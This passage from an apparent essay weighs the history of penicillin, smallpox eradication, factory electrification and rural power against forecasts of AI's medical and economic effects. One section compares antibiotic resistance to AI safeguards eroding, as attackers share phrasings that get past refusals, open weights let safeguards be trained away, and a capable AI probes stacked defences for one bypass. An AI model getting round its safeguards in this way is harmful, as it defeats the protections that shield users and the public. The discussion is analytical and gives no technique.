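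The drugs also helped white Americans more than Black Americans, the reverse of what happened with chlorinated water. A plausible reason is that chlorine reached everyone connected to the water supply, while patients needed a doctor, and often money, to get a drug. The economist Damian Clarke and his co-authors studied people who had access to sulfa drugs early in life and found that later opportunities affected how much a healthy infancy benefited them economically. They cite barriers to women's work as an example of limited opportunity. Medical AI could widen gaps in the same way if patients needed a well-equipped doctor to get it.

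### Penicillin from 1928 to 1945

In London in 1928, Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a culture plate. He published the finding the next year, but the active substance, penicillin, broke down easily, and neither he nor the chemists who tried could purify it. Fleming mostly used the unpurified liquid to clear unwanted bacteria from laboratory cultures. Serious work on penicillin as a drug began only in 1939, at Oxford, under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain.

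In May 1940 the Oxford team infected eight mice with a lethal dose of streptococci and gave four of them penicillin. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive. Treating people was much harder because the mould produced so little penicillin. In February 1941 Albert Alexander, a policeman, became the first patient to receive the Oxford team's penicillin. He improved, but the supply ran out and he died.

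The notes to AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) describe how penicillin production grew in the United States. The first patient to get American penicillin, in March 1942, used half the country's supply. By June there was enough for ten patients. A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that the mould grew much better in corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch. The War Production Board planned distribution to the troops in 1943, and factories had 2.3 million doses ready for the invasion of Normandy in 1944. By June 1945 they were making over 646 billion units a year. That would treat about 540,000 people at the 1.2 million units each that the first syphilis patients received.

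Penicillin was delayed twice between its discovery in 1928 and the Normandy landings in 1944. For about a decade, hardly anyone followed up the discovery, because few scientists had both the chemical skill and a reason to try. Then, from 1940, everyone involved knew what the drug could do but could not make enough of it. The war did little to shorten the first delay, but it helped with the second by providing a buyer for every dose, public money for factories, and permission for rival companies to share results, which antitrust law would normally have discouraged.

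Smarter researchers, or an AI that had read everything, might have shortened the first delay by years. Shortening the second required fermentation tanks, steel and trials of one mould strain after another, and intelligence could have helped with only part of that. A company can copy a finished AI model almost for free, but any drug that AI helps to invent would still need a factory.

### Did penicillin cause a sudden break?

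AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looked at syphilis as one of a series of cases in which a technology might have caused a sudden jump in progress. Penicillin is a natural candidate because doctors credit it with a steep fall in the disease. The group measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, and counted jumps of more than ten years as large.

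The data contain no such jump. Reported syphilis cases fell by about 80 per cent over 15 years, and the largest single change, in 1944, was equal to four years of earlier progress. Deaths were furthest ahead of their trend, by five years, around 1940, before American penicillin existed. AI Impacts found this strange and suggested that it might be misunderstanding something. The only other cause it could find was a national campaign of public education, blood testing and treatment that the Surgeon General, Thomas Parran, launched in 1938. It also had no case figures from before 1941, so it had almost no earlier trend to compare later cases with.

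Syphilis deaths usually come many years after infection, so a drug that cured every new patient from 1944 onwards would have lowered the death rate only gradually. Penicillin's effect on patients was much more abrupt. The previous treatment, arsenic and bismuth, took about a year of injections and had serious side effects. It cured over 90 per cent of those who finished it, but perhaps only a quarter of patients received even the minimum curative dose. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone finished.

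Multiplying the two rates gives about 23 cures per 100 patients with the old drugs. Penicillin gives about 85 using the best early results, or about 60 using the poorer ones that doctors reported after May 1944. AI Impacts warns that the old and new cure rates may not measure the same thing, but a difference this large would remain even if the rates were well off. Penicillin was roughly as likely as the old drugs to cure someone who completed the course, so most of its advantage came from being easier to tolerate.

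These studies are a better guide to AI than the usual story of a miracle drug. A tool that performs no better than an expert can have a large effect if many more people can use it, and comparing peak performance would not reveal that effect. National statistics may also show a gradual change when the change was sudden for the people who got the technology first.

### What a campaign adds to an invention

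Penicillin did not eliminate syphilis. Do, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *After Reaching Its Highest Levels since 1950s, Incidence of Syphilis*, found that new cases among American adults declined in 2023 from their highest level in some 70 years. Another medical success, effective HIV drugs, contributed to the earlier rise. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, researchers estimated in 2026 that without these drugs there would have been 81 per cent fewer syphilis cases between 1996 and 2008. They attributed the difference partly to people taking more sexual risks once HIV was less deadly. The supply of penicillin is also fragile. Sweeney (2024), in *Surge in syphilis cases leads some providers to ration penicillin*, reported that Nashville's health department began reserving its injectable penicillin for pregnant women in mid-2023, because doctors consider no other treatment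 safe for them.

The eradication of smallpox shows how much organisation can add to an existing technology. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796. Rich countries gradually eliminated the disease through vaccination, but in 1967 it still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The World Health Organization intensified its campaign that year, 171 years after Jenner's test. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

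The campaign used some new technology, including a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a forked needle that made each vial go about four times as far. But its most important change was in method. Vaccinating everyone is wasteful where records are poor, so teams searched for each outbreak, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them.

Smallpox was also an unusually easy target. It infected only humans, nearly every case had a visible rash, and one vaccination protected people for years. It was less contagious than measles. If each case infects *R* others when nobody is immune, an epidemic shrinks once the immune share of the population passes 1 − 1/*R*. That share is 80 per cent for smallpox, with *R* at about 5, and 93 per cent for measles, with *R* at about 15. The United States had reduced measles cases to a record low by 1998, according to CDC's companion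 report on childhood vaccines, but the virus still circulates worldwide.

In discussing economic development, Amodei distinguishes developing a cure from eradicating a disease. He also argues that biomedicine has an unusually good record because people generally use new treatments once they exist. That is mostly right for patients in rich countries; penicillin, for example, went from a handful of patients to a mass product in three years. For the world as a whole, the smallpox vaccine and the cheap cure for syphilis fit his claim poorly. AI's medical benefits need a separate forecast from its medical discoveries, because the benefits depend on health workers, budgets and trust.

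### Can AI speed up discovery tenfold?

Amodei argues that discoveries could come at ten or more times the present rate, based on how past ones happened. A small number of researchers made them, often the same people repeatedly, which he takes as a sign of skill rather than luck. Scientists also often had the necessary knowledge for years before making a discovery. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Successful projects were often small and underfunded. Most of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so many AI systems could pursue them at once.

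Penicillin supports his second and third points, since the clue was in print for a decade and the Oxford team was short of money. The other evidence is weaker than it looks. Scientists who have made one discovery get better laboratories and students, which help them make the next regardless of their skill. Clues are also easy to recognise in hindsight. In 1929, Fleming's paper was one of many reports of substances that killed bacteria, most of which never became drugs.

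Amodei lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, and experiments on animals or people can take months or years.
- **Data.** Biologists have plenty of measurements but few that isolate one effect from thousands of others.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are too tangled or chaotic for anyone to predict.
- **People.** Laws, habits and clinical trials slow things down, and an AI that behaves well would respect them.
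- **Physical laws.** These are absolute.

He expects intelligence to eventually find ways around most of these limits, for example by inventing a test in cells that replaces one in animals. Because some delays would remain, he doubts that a century of progress could happen in a single year.

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty considers the first and third limits more serious than Amodei does. Putting a new piece of DNA into cells, a step in most molecular biology experiments, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. A designed protein of 1,000 units needs 3,000 letters of DNA, which cost about ten cents each, a price that has not fallen since 2020. Experiments also fail for reasons that no database records. One group took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. Researchers still have to run experiments to answer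 even simple questions, such as whether a plant gene will work inside a common bacterium.

Readers who discussed Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong made the opposite objection, that he had underestimated AI by imagining systems only somewhat cleverer than the best humans. One wrote that nobody could be confident that every bottleneck would remain if far more intellectual labour were spent on it than civilisation has ever spent on any subject. Amodei argues that extra intelligence has diminishing returns. He told the journalist Ross Douthat that in some biological problems "at some level you just have to try things", a remark quoted in the post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*. The history of penicillin supports him on this point, because knowing exactly what to make was not enough to produce it in quantity.

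### Trials, and the state of AI-designed drugs

Most of the disagreement about medicine is about clinical trials. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline in the United States or Europe. Suppose that finding a drug takes five years and testing it takes seven and a half. If AI makes the first stage ten times faster, the total falls from 12.5 years to 8, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. If trials also shrank to a year, as Amodei has suggested they might, the total would fall to 1.5 years, a speed-up of more than eight times.

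Even if each drug still took eight years, ten times as many could eventually emerge each year if AI found ten times as many good candidates. That would require ten times as many trial sites, patients and reviewers. Amodei predicts that without reform, AI will overload the system of trials and reviews.

His argument that trials can shrink rests on statistics. To detect a drug's effect reliably, a trial needs roughly

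*n* = 16 · σ² / δ²

patients in each group, where δ is the average difference the drug makes and σ measures how much patients vary. A drug with an effect of one fifth of σ needs about 400 patients per group, and one with an effect as large as σ needs 16. Most modern drugs work only slightly, so their trials are huge. Penicillin's effect was so large that eight mice were nearly enough to see it. Amodei also cites the Covid vaccines, which regulators cleared in nine months.

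A drug's strong effect does not shorten every part of a trial. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000 will probably escape notice unless about 3,000 people take the drug, however well it works. A drug against dementia may also need years of follow-up. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, calls the idea of one-year trials common but flawed, because a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier. More broadly, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) that he considers institutional and legal constraints more binding than Amodei does. Amodei partly concedes this by proposing reforms such as accepting AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests and using existing patient data in place of some untreated volunteers.

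AI-designed drugs had made modest progress by the end of 2025. That August, a team under James Collins at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described antibiotics that generative AI had designed from scratch. The software generated more than 36 million compounds, chemists made 24 of them, and seven killed bacteria selectively. Two worked in mice, one against gonorrhoea and the other against MRSA, a staphylococcus that resists many drugs. Penicillin was at the same stage in 1940, when it had been shown to work in mice.

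Other kinds of drug are further along. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a lung-scarring disease and to design a drug for it, rentosertib. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could exhale about 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could exhale about 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging but preliminary, because each group had only around 18 patients. In December 2025 Takeda reported success in final-stage trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. Its discoverers relied heavily on simulating the physics of molecules, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug.

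A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues found that molecules companies had discovered with AI passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, 80 to 90 per cent of the time, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 per cent passed, which is close to the historical average. The number of molecules was small, but the results fit the view that AI has become good at designing molecules and is not yet better than people at predicting which ones would help a patient. As late as June 2026, Amodei wrote that nobody knows exactly how AI will speed up biomedical innovation.

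Low sales may limit the supply of new antibiotics more than the difficulty of discovering them does. Doctors reserve a new antibiotic for infections that nothing else can treat, so its maker sells little of it. The American company Achaogen won approval for one in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the next year. AI could lower the cost of discovering such drugs and still leave them unprofitable.

### Resistance as an analogy for failing safeguards

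Doctors ration new antibiotics because bacteria adapt to them. A drug kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the few that resist it, which multiply and can pass their resistance genes to other species. In one London hospital the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from 14 per cent in 1946 to 59 per cent in 1948. Researchers estimate that resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths worldwide in 2019. Each patient benefits from a dose, but the resulting loss of effectiveness harms everyone, so people use more antibiotics than is good for them collectively.

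The proposed parallel is with the safeguards on AI models, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Attackers try many phrasings, then keep and share those that get through, so a safeguard that worked at release works less well a month later. Competition between developers can also weaken safeguards, because a company that skimps on precautions leaves most of the harm to others, as the towns upstream did in Massachusetts. Both comparisons are fair, but the second is stronger because a doctor who prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic has the same kind of incentive.

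The mechanism of antibiotic resistance carries over less well to AI. Every use of an antibiotic, even a proper one, favours resistant bacteria, whereas asking a chatbot for a recipe does not weaken its refusals. Rationing ordinary use, the standard remedy for resistance, would therefore protect AI safeguards very little, although limiting how many times one person can probe a model might help.

AI safeguards and antibiotics also differ in how they can be repaired. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change its filters for every user within hours, whereas replacing a failed antibiotic takes a decade or more. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot recall the copies, and anyone with modest skill can train the safeguards away. That loss is more permanent than antibiotic resistance, which sometimes fades after doctors stop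 using the drug.

Roughly one tuberculosis bacterium in a million resists the drug isoniazid by chance, and one in 100 million resists rifampicin. A patient's lungs can hold hundreds of millions of bacteria, so some will survive either drug alone. Only about one bacterium in 10¹⁴ resists both, so the two together usually leave no survivors. The argument for stacking several AI safeguards is similar, but the probabilities multiply only if the safeguards fail independently. Bacteria mutate at random, while a human attacker or a capable AI can study all the safeguards and look for one approach that gets past them all.

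Not every microbe develops resistance to antibiotics. The bacterium that causes syphilis has remained susceptible to penicillin for some 80 years, for reasons biologists do not fully understand. Resistance is a strong tendency with exceptions, so the history of antibiotics does not show that AI safeguards must decay.

Drug regulation may be the more useful comparison for managing AI. Amodei writes that at the current stage the best analogies for AI are cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy and can kill many people if their makers are careless. He wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, and he wants the government to be able to block their release. The United States took a similar step with drugs because of sulfa. In 1937 a company sold a sulfa syrup made with a poisonous solvent, without testing its safety, and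 it killed about 100 people, many of them children. The following year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

Congress acted quickly because the harm was visible, and investigators traced it to one product within weeks. A regulator can also test a drug against the condition it is meant to treat, and the molecule doesn't change after approval. But an AI model has no single intended use, and its users can connect it to new tools after testing.

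## Electrification: factory records, regional comparisons and a field experiment

Penicillin was scarce for years, but doctors knew how to use it as soon as factories made enough. Factory owners could buy electric motors from the 1880s, yet they took about 40 years to get the most out of them. The American economist Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which pointed out that in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took about two more decades to reach half, and manufacturing productivity did not jump until the 1920s.

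Economists who expect slow effects from AI often rely on David's explanation, the standard example of complementary investment. Newer studies accept most of his account of how factories changed but dispute how long the change had to take. Researchers have also studied electricity in homes and on farms, finding large benefits in the United States but almost none in an experiment in Kenya.

### From one shaft to many motors

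In a steam-powered factory, one large engine usually drove every machine. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the arrangement from the writings of engineers who worked with it. The engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, and other belts ran to the floors above through holes in the ceiling, which could also let fire spread. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and friction in them consumed between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. When a shaft broke, a whole room stopped work. Managers had to set machines in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the next step in production was at the far end of the building.

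The first factory owners to electrify replaced only the engine. A textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, put motors in its basement near the old steam engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but its weavers worked as before.

During the 1890s engineers began to divide factory shafting into shorter shafts, each turned by its own motor and serving one group of machines. They called this group drive. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Managers could run one department at night without turning the shafts in the others, and they could build wings at any angle to the main building. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so the saving lowered the total cost by less than 1 per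 cent.

The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. It needed up to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because a shared motor only has to meet the average demand of its group, while a single machine's motor must meet that machine's peak. But unit drive removed the shafts and belts, so managers could put machines in the order of the work, cranes could carry heavy pieces to any part of the floor, and a breakdown stopped one machine instead of a roomful. In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker told a technical society that factories often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. He had co-founded a company that made electric motors, so he had a reason to choose flattering examples.

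### The jump in productivity

Devine's figures can be used to compare the spread of motors with productivity in American manufacturing. The table gives both productivity measures relative to their 1899 levels.

| Year | Motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
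| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Between 1899 and 1919 workers produced more per hour, but firms needed much more equipment and buildings for each unit of output. Economists combine the two measures into total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Its growth rate is roughly

*g* = *s* · *g*_L + (1 − *s*) · *g*_K

where *g*_L is the growth of output per hour, *g*_K is the growth of output per unit of capital, and *s* is labour's share of income. If *s* is 0.7, the figures for 1899 to 1919 give 0.7 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 1.8, or about 0.3 per cent a year. For the 1920s they give 0.7 × 5.4 + 0.3 × 4.2, or about 5 per cent a year. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, reach similar results, with growth below 1 per cent a year for some three decades and above 5 per cent from 1919 to 1929. Output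 rose by 64 per cent in that decade, although employees worked 5 per cent fewer hours.

The improvement was also unusually broad. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. They compare this with yeast, which raises the whole loaf, and contrast it with the mushroom-like growth of later decades, which was concentrated in a few industries. This breadth makes a shared cause more likely than a run of separate inventions, and nearly all factories used electric power.

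### Why owners waited

One cause of the delay was that old factories still worked. A hypothetical steam plant makes an article for 70 cents in wages, fuel and materials. A new electric plant could make it for 55 cents, plus 25 cents to pay for the building and machines, or 80 cents in all. Anyone building from scratch should choose electricity, because a new steam plant would cost 95 cents an article. But the owner of the existing steam plant has already paid for it, so it is cheaper to keep using it. One shoe factory in Maine kept its electrically driven line shafts until 1962.

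Electricity also had to become cheaper and easier to buy. In 1909 most factory motors still ran on electricity generated on site. By 1919 most ran on power from utility companies, which had merged small systems and installed large steam turbines. David and Wright attribute this change partly to state regulation, which freed the utilities from control by individual towns and helped them raise capital for regional networks. Utility prices fell substantially in real terms after about 1914.

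Machine makers also needed time. Devine reports that in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range to unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. In 1905 Detroit's power company offered to lend manufacturers motors and install them free, because few owners could work out the best arrangement alone.

Some of this chronology is uncertain because nobody collected comprehensive figures on how many factories used line shafts, group drive or unit drive. Devine inferred that unit drive became common only after the First World War from engineers' continuing debates, the machines manufacturers were selling, and when utilities could supply the power. The motor shares in the table can't show when unit drive spread, because they count a motor the same way whether it turns one lathe or 1,200 looms. A better indicator is the capacity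 of secondary motors, which drove machines and tools on the factory floor. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports a strong association between the spread of these motors and the productivity surge of the 1920s, but other causes could explain an association across one decade.

### The part that electricity did not cause

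David came to think that motors were only part of the explanation. He and Wright also point to the end of mass immigration from Europe. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. War then interrupted immigration, and Congress ended most of it with laws passed in the early 1920s. Hourly industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. This suited electrified factories, where one unreliable worker could hold up a continuous flow of work.

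Britain provides a rough check. Its electricity supply was fragmented until Parliament created a national board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. British factories then adopted electric power quickly, and by the end of the 1930s they used it about as widely as American ones. Output per unit of capital rose in every group of British manufacturing industries, as it did in nearly all the American ones. But total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6 per cent before the war.

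That was a real improvement, and it supports the idea that electric motors saved capital wherever owners installed them. It also suggests that motors alone did not produce growth of 5 per cent. David and Wright think America's expanding high schools were important because they supplied workers who could learn new routines quickly, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining without a replacement. But two countries are too few to isolate the cause, and Britain had other troubles in the 1920s, including lost export markets and an overvalued pound.

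### Fast gains near cheap power

The most serious challenge to David comes from *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a simpler reason for the delay: electricity was not yet worth buying for most firms. The paper argues that firms should have gained from electricity early where it was cheap.

Early power companies could not send electricity far at a reasonable cost, and hydroelectric plants produced it much more cheaply than coal did. Fiszbein and colleagues therefore compared counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant with counties farther away. They also compared industries that had used a lot of power per unit of output in 1890, such as iron and steel or flour milling, with industries that had used little. If electricity mattered, the first kind of industry should have pulled ahead of the second by more in counties near hydropower.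 In outline, they estimated

growth since 1890 = *γ* × (power use in 1890) × (hydropower nearby) + industry effect + county effect

The industry effect removes anything that helped an industry everywhere, and the county effect removes anything that helped all of a county's industries, such as a good river for shipping. This leaves *γ* to measure the extra gain of power-hungry industries in places with cheap electricity.

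Fiszbein and colleagues found that gain as early as 1900. By 1920, productivity in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use, relative to one at the 25th, had grown 10 per cent faster in places near hydropower than in places farther away. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the affected factories had also bought more equipment, divided work among more occupations, and replaced some skilled craftsmen with less skilled workers. When the researchers ignored location and compared only industries, they found the same long lags as earlier studies. They attribute the slow national gain to the slow spread of cheap power.

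Power plants may have opened where industries that used a lot of power were about to grow anyway. Fiszbein and colleagues think this unlikely because many early plants served mainly street lights and trams. They also found no clear sign that those industries were already ahead in 1880 in the counties that later had hydropower. The sample covers a third to a half of American manufacturing in most years, but it includes only large urban areas.

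The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Fiszbein and colleagues measure output per worker, while David's puzzle is about total factor productivity, which measures output relative to all inputs. Nationally, output per hour rose by 28 per cent between 1899 and 1919, but much of that gain came from extra capital. Factories near hydropower also added capital, so their output per worker could have risen long before their total factor productivity did. Even so, the evidence that these factories reorganised within a decade counts against the idea that people needed 40 years to learn how to use electricity. Expensive power and serviceable old buildings explain more of the delay than slow learning does.

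Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, used data on individual North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926 and also found that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Such comparisons can exaggerate the gain if better-run firms electrified first.

Workers shared unevenly in the gains. Average wages rose in the plants Damron studied, although he describes the effects on workers as mixed. Fiszbein and colleagues found that labour's share of output fell at first, but that electricity created more jobs, mostly lower-paid, than it destroyed. Employment grew where firms were small. Where firms were large, productivity rose but employment did not, probably because small firms had to cut prices and so sold more, while large ones could keep prices up and take the savings as profit.

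### Farms, pumps and infant health

Power companies wired cities first, because a mile of line served hundreds of customers there but might serve three or four in the countryside. In 1930, fewer than one in ten American farms had electricity. From 1935 a new federal agency, the Rural Electrification Administration, lent money to farmers' cooperatives to build their own lines, and by 1960 nearly every farm had power.

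*Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini, 2020) compares rural counties that gained access to the electricity grid earlier with those that gained it later. Farm employment, the farm population and the value of rural property all rose in the counties that gained access, while local business outside farming changed little. The rise in property values reflects what buyers would pay for the comfort and saved labour that electricity brought, as well as the extra crops. By this measure, the benefits exceeded the cost of the lines even in thinly populated areas. Counties with early access also grew faster for decades after the others had been connected.

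Lewis (2018), in *Infant Health, Women's Fertility, and Rural Electrification in the United States*, found that infant mortality fell as electricity reached the countryside. Electricity doesn't directly improve a baby's health, so the benefit must have come from the appliances families used. An electric pump could bring running water to a farmhouse where people had carried it from a well, which made it much easier to wash hands, bottles and nappies. A refrigerator kept milk from spoiling, and a washing machine freed hours for other work, including childcare. Several of these appliances prevent infection in the same way as city waterworks and sewers.

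Electricity could not have added many years to the average life in this way. American infant mortality fell from about 65 deaths per 1,000 births in 1930 to 26 in 1960. If electricity in the home caused a third of that fall, which is a generous assumption, it saved 13 babies in every 1,000. If each of them lived for 68 more years, life expectancy at birth would have risen by about 0.9 years, similar to what sulfa drugs added in six years.

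Generating the power also did harm. In *Canary in a Coal Mine*, Karen Clay, Lewis and Severnini (2016) found that new coal-fired power stations in the mid-twentieth century tended to raise infant deaths in counties where most homes already had electricity. Families there breathed the extra smoke but gained little, because they already had pumps and refrigerators.

### A lottery for grid connections in Kenya

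Studies of the American grid assume that counties that got electricity early and late would otherwise have developed alike. Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram avoided this assumption in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (2020) by randomly assigning subsidies for grid connections. They worked in 150 communities in western Kenya that already had a transformer, which lowers the voltage of a power line for household use. Most homes nearby were still unconnected, and a connection usually cost $398.

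In 75 of the communities, households could still get a connection at that price. The researchers split the other 75 into three equal groups and offered connections for $284 in one, for $171 in another and for free in the third. Nearly all households accepted a free connection, but fewer than a quarter paid $171 and fewer than a tenth paid $284. Connecting many neighbours at once made each connection much cheaper to build, but the total households were willing to pay was still far below the construction cost.

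The researchers surveyed the communities again about 16 and 32 months after the connections and found no meaningful improvement in economic, health or educational outcomes, even for families who did not have to pay for their connection. Newly connected households used very little electricity.

Random assignment makes this experiment the strongest causal evidence in the electrification literature, but only on a narrow question. It lasted less than three years and tested connections for individual homes, so it could not detect benefits that take a generation to appear or that come from factories locating where there is power.

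### Why the results differ between places

Low use explains most of the contrast with American farms. A 10-watt bulb used five hours a day consumes 1.5 kilowatt-hours a month, while a small refrigerator consumes about 30. A family that can afford only bulbs and a phone charger gets better light and a charged phone, but not running water or safer milk. American farmers in the 1940s were far richer than Kenyan farmers are now, could sell what they produced with electric machinery, and could borrow from a federal agency to buy appliances. A refrigerator is also a poor investment if the power fails often, and Lee, Miguel and Wolfram mention unreliable supply, credit shortages and bureaucratic delays as reasons for low demand in Kenya.

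Poverty does not always prevent gains, though. Taryn Dinkelman's *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* (2011) found that electrification in rural South Africa raised women's employment by about nine percentage points within five years, apparently because electric cooking and lighting freed them from housework. Dinkelman separated the effect of electricity from that of local prosperity by using the slope of the land, which changes the cost of laying lines. This method is less reliable than a lottery, since flat land may help people find work in other ways. Still, many of the South African homes cooked with electricity and few of the Kenyan ones did, which could explain why the results differed.

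### Complementary investment, and what depended on circumstances

An electrical connection was of little use to factories or farms until people added other equipment and made other changes. Factory owners needed small motors, redesigned machine tools and a new floor plan, and farm families needed pumps and appliances. The speed of these additions depended on who had to make them. An owner with cheap power could rearrange a workshop within a few years. Building a regional grid, replacing usable factories and educating a workforce took decades, because no single firm could do it or because nobody had a reason to hurry. Anyone who predicts that AI will also be slow should therefore specify which of these additions AI lacks.

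A new source of power does not always lead factories to reorganise. Devine points out that when American manufacturers had earlier switched from water wheels to steam engines, they kept the same shafts and belts, and factory layouts hardly changed. Small steam engines wasted far more fuel than large ones, so it made sense to use one large engine and carry its motion around the building. Electric motors let owners supply the right amount of power where they needed it and turn it off when they did not.

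Qadri and colleagues would call this freedom in placing machines a structural consequence of electricity, since it follows from how motors work. Output per unit of capital rose in both Britain and America once factories had motors, despite the differences between the two economies. The need for wires and for equipment to plug in is also structural.

The timing and size of the gains depended on state regulators, a war, immigration laws and high schools in America, and on an act of Parliament in Britain. On American farms, which private companies had thought unprofitable to serve, they depended on a government willing to lend to cooperatives. David and Wright think this history justifies patience with a new technology that has not yet raised productivity, but they reject the idea that it proves a surge must come or shows when.

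## AI adoption and productivity figures set beside those of electricity

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that AI will change the economy as slowly as electricity did. Much of their argument can now be checked against several surveys of how many people and firms use AI, how much they use it and what they get from it.

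### The argument for slow effects

The title causes misunderstandings. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to have profound effects. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society as other general purpose technologies did, through people and institutions that decide how to use it. Their economic forecast has four steps:

1. AI affects the economy when people use it, not when researchers invent it.
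2. Safety, the time people need to learn, and the need to reorganise work all limit how fast use can grow.
3. These limits also held back electricity and the internet.
4. So AI's large economic effects will take decades to arrive, however fast the technology improves.

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, divides the path from invention to effect into four stages. Each stage has its own measure, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the next.

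| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | Unreliable output; the last steps of building a usable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

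Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their argument in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They thought it strange that many readers had come round to their view after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5. Their forecast does not assume that AI will stop improving, so the strength or weakness of a new model is not evidence for or against it. They also think that AI able to improve its own design would still face the same outside obstacles, though they conceded in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI reaches that point.

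Kapoor and Narayanan clarified in May 2026 that their case for slow effects on jobs depends on slow adoption, but that their case on misuse does not, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case on misuse relies instead on defenders being able to keep up. So even if they are right about the economy, the history of electricity is no reason to expect harm from criminals to come slowly.

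### Access is not use

Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release an AI feature to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but what matters is how many of them use it, for how long and for what. They criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook, Netflix and Spotify. Social networks grow slowly at first because they have little use until a user's friends join, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. Two months is also too short for people to have changed how they work.

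They add that ChatGPT grew only from 100 million to 200 million users in the following year, a sign that it had run out of curious early adopters. That part of the argument now looks weak because growth picked up again, with OpenAI reporting 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

Their figures on how people used ChatGPT are more persuasive. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Most users had evidently not known which model to pick, or had not bothered. This supports the distinction between access and use, but it also shows that a developer can sometimes remove an obstacle for every user at once, which nobody could do for thousands of factories full of shafts and belts.

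### Why surveys put AI use anywhere from 18 to 86 per cent

The best continuous record of AI use by American firms is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Census Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating so that each business answers once every 12 weeks. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". That wording was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The survey now asks about use in any business function.

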